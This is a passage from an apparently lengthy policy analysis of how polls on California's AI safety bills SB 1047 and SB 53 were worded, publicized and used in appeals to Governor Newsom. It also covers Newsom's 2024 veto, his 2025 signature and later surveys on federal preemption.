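That question named supporters such as Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and opponents such as Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. It also introduced the argument that the bill would burden startups and smaller companies. Support fell from 68% on the opening question to 50% on this one among Democrats, and from 53% to 47% among Republicans. The larger fall among Democrats suggests that the names affected the answers, because Pelosi and Breed are Democrats and Musk by then backed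 Donald Trump. If the argument about startups had caused most of the drop, support among Republicans would more likely have fallen as much or more.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration between both sides". The term usually means a study that people who disagree design together, so that neither can later blame the method. Colson and Ball did design the poll together, but "both sides" is somewhat overstated, because the Chamber and the technology companies took no part and never agreed to accept the result. Ball was also a moderate critic of the bill. On a Lawfare podcast, he called its transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general for the industry". In an essay after the veto, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he warned that "public sentiment about AI" could make a broad anti-AI alliance the easiest path for the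 bill's supporters, so he evidently did not think the public was on the industry's side.

### What random assignment could add

When two people with different views agree that a question is fair, that is useful evidence that it is, but others may still disagree. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes a Blue Rose Research poll in much the same way that Wiener criticized the Chamber's. It objects that respondents had to choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies that might profit while eliminating jobs. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws, tried to word its own survey neutrally, but several respondents complained that it was biased in favor of the AI industry.

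A split-sample experiment would avoid the argument over which wording is neutral, but neither AIPI nor the Chamber reported running one on SB 1047. Research from 2025 and 2026 on AI regulation addresses the problem less directly.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest in method and reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe policies whose features vary at random and estimate how much each feature changes people's support. On average, respondents favored safety over innovation as the aim of regulation, whatever the AI was used for, and this held in every country. They also preferred government authority to private authority. Because the descriptions varied at random, these results are hard to attribute to a single slanted description. They therefore support the view that AIPI's and Binder's polls picked up a real preference.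 They do not show how voters react when told that a particular bill will eliminate jobs.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults nationwide from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Many found the argument that regulation may harm innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties still ended up in favor of all five proposals for domestic regulation. This suggests that innovation arguments are not enough to turn most people against AI regulation. However, the survey did not randomly withhold the arguments from some respondents, so it cannot show how much they reduced support.

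*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law. The lab compared them with control groups that had not taken part, so the design measures the effect of discussion, not of question wording. The Colorado law also deals with algorithms that make decisions about people, not with frontier models.

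A direct test on SB 1047 would have been simple. A pollster could have given half of a sample the Chamber's description and the other half the joint poll's, with the same answer choices. Within each half, a random half could have answered the question about 11 million jobs first. With 1,000 respondents, each comparison would set 500 people against 500, and the margin of error on the difference would be

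1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points before any allowance for weighting. That is precise enough to detect an effect a fraction of the size of the 37-point gap, and it would have needed no more interviews than the Chamber or AIPI had already paid for.

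## Appeals to Newsom in 2024 and 2025, and the surveys on SB 53

The California Chamber of Commerce publicized its poll in late August 2024, shortly before the Legislature's final votes on SB 1047. Politico's California newsletter reported the poll's finding that, among likely voters, opponents of the bill outnumbered supporters. The Chamber had not yet published its questions, and according to The American Prospect it added the full results only later that day. Politico's readers also saw AIPI's new figure of 70% support, so they knew the polls disagreed but could not check the Chamber's wording to see why.

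### Letters, releases and Newsom's answer in 2024

Opponents were already writing to Newsom with economic arguments. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, called the bill's requirements premature, said they would duplicate federal efforts, and cited a McKinsey estimate of what generative AI would add to the economy. Five days later, eight groups urged a veto in a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They wrote that the bill would do nothing for California's lead in AI "and everything to undercut it".

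On 6 September, supporters of SB 1047 posted an open letter on Change.org, *Governor Newsom*, which put support for the bill at 77% of California voters, "and even more after they hear details about the bill". Both claims come from Binder's May poll, which asked about an unnamed proposal. The letter calls this polling "recent", but it was more than three months old, and Wiener had substantially amended the bill since.

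Newsom spoke about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, adding that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". But he also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). None of the remarks Bloomberg quoted concerned voters' opinions.

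The next day, Economic Security Project Action announced that "an overwhelming 80% of registered voters" nationwide wanted Newsom to sign. It added that Binder had found 77% of California voters "favoring the bill", although Binder had not named the bill. It also cited the Latino Community Foundation's poll, at 75%. These were the three highest results available, and the group left out AIPI's polls of California voters, whose results ranged from 59% to 70%. Teri Olle said in the same release that the polling showed a "vast majority" distrusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Her best evidence was Binder's poll, which covered trust, unlike the two questions in the published YouGov toplines.

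Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

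He wrote about the public as people the state should protect, and did not mention polls or public support for the bill.

The polls did not test Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Binder and YouGov described a rule for "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" and did not ask whether those were the right systems to regulate. A voter could support the proposal and still agree with Newsom that smaller models needed rules too. Newsom vetoed a bill that most respondents with an opinion wanted him to sign, but he endorsed the general aim that had made it popular.

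After the veto, the sponsors made a stronger claim from Binder's figure. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill, alongside labor unions and employees of AI companies. But Binder's respondents had only answered a survey, and many had probably never heard of the proposal before the interview. The sponsors also reported that more than 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 had signed a petition. Those numbers are small for California, but these people knew about the bill and cared enough to act.

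### Lovely's argument after the veto

Garrison Lovely argued in The Guardian in October 2024 that Newsom had killed a popular bill because the AI industry wanted him to. Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned the favorable polls and that opponents called them biased. He replied that six statewide polls had presented arguments on both sides and that even the poll conducted jointly with a critic found 62% support. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, republished the article.

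His claim about the six polls is probably right for four of them. He did not name them, but supporters of the bill were behind exactly six polls of Californians: Binder's, AIPI's three, the Latino Community Foundation's and the joint poll. AIPI's July poll and the joint poll gave both sides' arguments in their main questions. AIPI's early August poll asked respondents whose arguments they agreed with more, so it included both sides at some point. The Democratic strategist whom Lovely had consulted for The American Prospect wrote that AIPI's late August question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", which makes it less likely that AIPI raised support in that poll by dropping the opposing case.

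Lovely's description does not fit Binder's question, which was one-sided. It can't be checked against the sixth poll, the Latino Community Foundation's, without the wording of that poll's question. Lovely also wrote that 80% of "Americans" thought Newsom should sign, but YouGov interviewed only registered voters.

Lovely attributes the veto to the industry's access to politicians. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto, and by Lovely's count the first three signatories had together taken more than $4 million from the technology industry over their careers. He thought Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill was probably decisive.

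Opponents had the means to influence Newsom, but this doesn't show that they changed his mind. He may have shared their view of the bill from the start, and he wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Signing those bills does not refute Lovely, however, since the industry fought SB 1047 hardest.

Support for the bill was also shallow enough that a governor could ignore it. In July, 34% of AIPI's respondents had no view on whether Newsom should sign it. Voters who first hear of a bill from a pollster are unlikely to punish a governor for vetoing it two months later.

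### No polls on SB 53

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least eight times between May and September 2024. In 2025, neither AIPI nor SB 53's supporters or opponents appear to have published a poll that named or described the bill.

Senator Scott Wiener's appeal to Newsom that September relied on endorsements. His office's release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quotes eight supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the heads of two technology companies and Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Russell said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than "sandwich shops". The release has no polling figures, but it includes the argument, unavailable in 2024, that the bill carried out recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen. That argument was probably more persuasive to him than another poll would have been.

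More than 20 technology and youth safety groups also wrote to Newsom supporting the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. They argued that children would be safer today if similar guardrails had existed when social media began.

### Surveys on the subject matter of SB 53

The most useful substitute for a poll on SB 53 is a survey by Carnegie California, the state program of a foreign policy think tank. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,601 California adults, whom YouGov interviewed between 27 June and 24 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Three of the questions are about policies similar to provisions of the bill.

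| Subject of the question | In favor | Closest provision of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting technology workers who speak out about illegal uses of AI | 79% | Protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law |
| Making AI companies safety-test their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they will prevent harm | 77% | Requires large developers to publish a plan, but has no general testing requirement |
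| Creating a public computing cluster for AI research | 45% | Sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute |

The whistleblower result is the firmest, with only 8% opposed and nearly equal support among Democrats (86%) and Republicans (84%). But the question is broader than the bill and hard to say no to, because it concerns people who report lawbreaking.

The question combines tests and plans, but SB 53 mainly requires plans. Respondents who cared only about testing would have agreed with the statement even though SB 53 did not give them what they wanted. The 77% therefore shows support for a policy somewhere between SB 1047 and SB 53. The statement also did not mention any cost.

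Fewer than half of respondents supported the computing cluster, even though Klaus and colleagues told them its goal was AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all". Among Democrats, 56% were in favor, while more Republicans opposed the cluster than supported it.

In the same survey, 53% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed. The survey also found that 66% considered AI important to California's economic growth and competitiveness. Many people evidently held both views, so valuing the industry did not by itself turn them against regulating it. This matters for interpreting the Chamber's 2024 poll, which had presented SB 1047 as a threat to the industry.

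The survey gives less support to the idea that voters share the bill's priorities. When asked which risks worried them most, 72% of respondents chose loss of privacy and 38% chose the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Binder and YouGov questions had mentioned biological weapons, so their respondents were reacting to a danger that most Californians do not list among their main worries. Klaus and colleagues note that low awareness may explain the 38% figure.

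Other dangers that SB 53 covers ranked higher, with 61% choosing cybersecurity harms and 56% loss of human control. But "cybersecurity" probably made respondents think of stolen passwords more often than an attack on the power grid, so the 61% overstates concern about catastrophes.

Carnegie's team had full control of the questions, but the survey had some ties to the bill's supporters. The Omidyar Network paid for it, and the network's chief executive was one of the eight people Wiener's office quoted in favor of SB 53. The president of Carnegie's parent organization had helped lead Newsom's expert group. Publication of the results cannot have affected Newsom's decision, because they appeared on 9 October, ten days after he signed the bill.

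The other statewide survey, TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), came out in August, while the bill was still before the Legislature. It covers 1,400 adults from an online panel, interviewed between 29 April and 8 May. TechEquity, an advocacy group, reports a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is the standard figure for a sample of 1,000. The other 400 people came from groups that the pollsters oversampled and then weighted back down, so they added little precision.

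TechEquity found that 70% of respondents wanted strong laws "to make AI fair" and thought voluntary rules did not go far enough. Elsewhere it describes the same 70% as wanting safeguards against "the most common harms". Neither description fits SB 53, which deals with rare disasters. As in the Carnegie survey, respondents were most concerned about harms they could already see, such as deepfakes (64%) and disinformation (59%), and fewer were concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons (34%).

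Among respondents, 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not. For the federal government, the figures were 32% and 64%. Focus group participants said legislators listened too much to the technology industry. People who want strong laws may therefore be suspicious of any particular law, especially one that technology companies have endorsed. TechEquity warned politicians that siding too closely with the industry could provoke a "popular backlash", but its immediate complaint was about a state agency's weakened rules on automated decisions, not SB 53.

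### Why Newsom signed SB 53

The differences between the bills could alone explain their different outcomes. California Assembly staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill added no new liability for harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

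Newsom was also involved much earlier in SB 53 than in SB 1047. After the 2024 veto, Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's objections while there was still time to change the bill. In 2025 he thanked Newsom's administration for working with him to refine SB 53. By then, Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. These recommendations were harder for the industry to dismiss because one of the group's leaders, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the group mostly endorsed policies like those Newsom had just vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability.

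The industry was divided too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only cautious support, and Meta called the new law "a positive step". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups remained opposed. If Lovely was right that industry pressure killed SB 1047, the weaker pressure in 2025 helps explain why Newsom signed SB 53, although the pressure was weaker partly because SB 53 was a weaker bill.

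Newsom's stated reasons fit this account. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), he said the law balanced public protection with a thriving industry. His office added that the law followed the experts' report and filled a gap left by the federal government. Newsom also said the law "builds public trust", but cited no evidence of what the public wanted.

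Majorities favored AI safety rules in both years, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, so the signature can't be credited to public opinion. No pollster asked the same question in both years, so it is also unknown whether support grew. Public concern may have had an earlier, less visible effect, for example by making it harder for Newsom to veto SB 1047 without promising to work on a replacement, but he has not said so.

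Newsom has since moved closer to SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In the order, he asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and "kill switches", according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down.

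### Polls against federal preemption

Supporters of state AI laws also use polls to oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and they began doing so before SB 53 passed. In a national survey of 1,022 voters, Common Sense Media found that 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, including Republicans by 50% to 31%. It also found that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option the Chamber's 2024 poll did not offer.

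The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports a survey of 866 likely voters in the southern California congressional district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom the advocacy group accuses of trying to weaken the state's AI laws. Public Policy Polling conducted the survey on 14 and 15 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Of those surveyed, 56% opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk from AI, which include SB 53.

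That result is notable for a district with a Republican congressman, but it depends on the word "weaken". Respondents might have answered differently if asked about replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national standard. The Tech Oversight Project also summarized the questions in its release instead of quoting them.

The group also asked whether each issue would make people less likely to vote for a candidate. On speeding up permits for data centers, 60% were opposed and 56% said it would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. On weakening chatbot laws, the figures were 58% and 53%. On catastrophic risk, they were 56% and 43%, so voters were nearly as likely to object but much less likely to say it would affect their vote.
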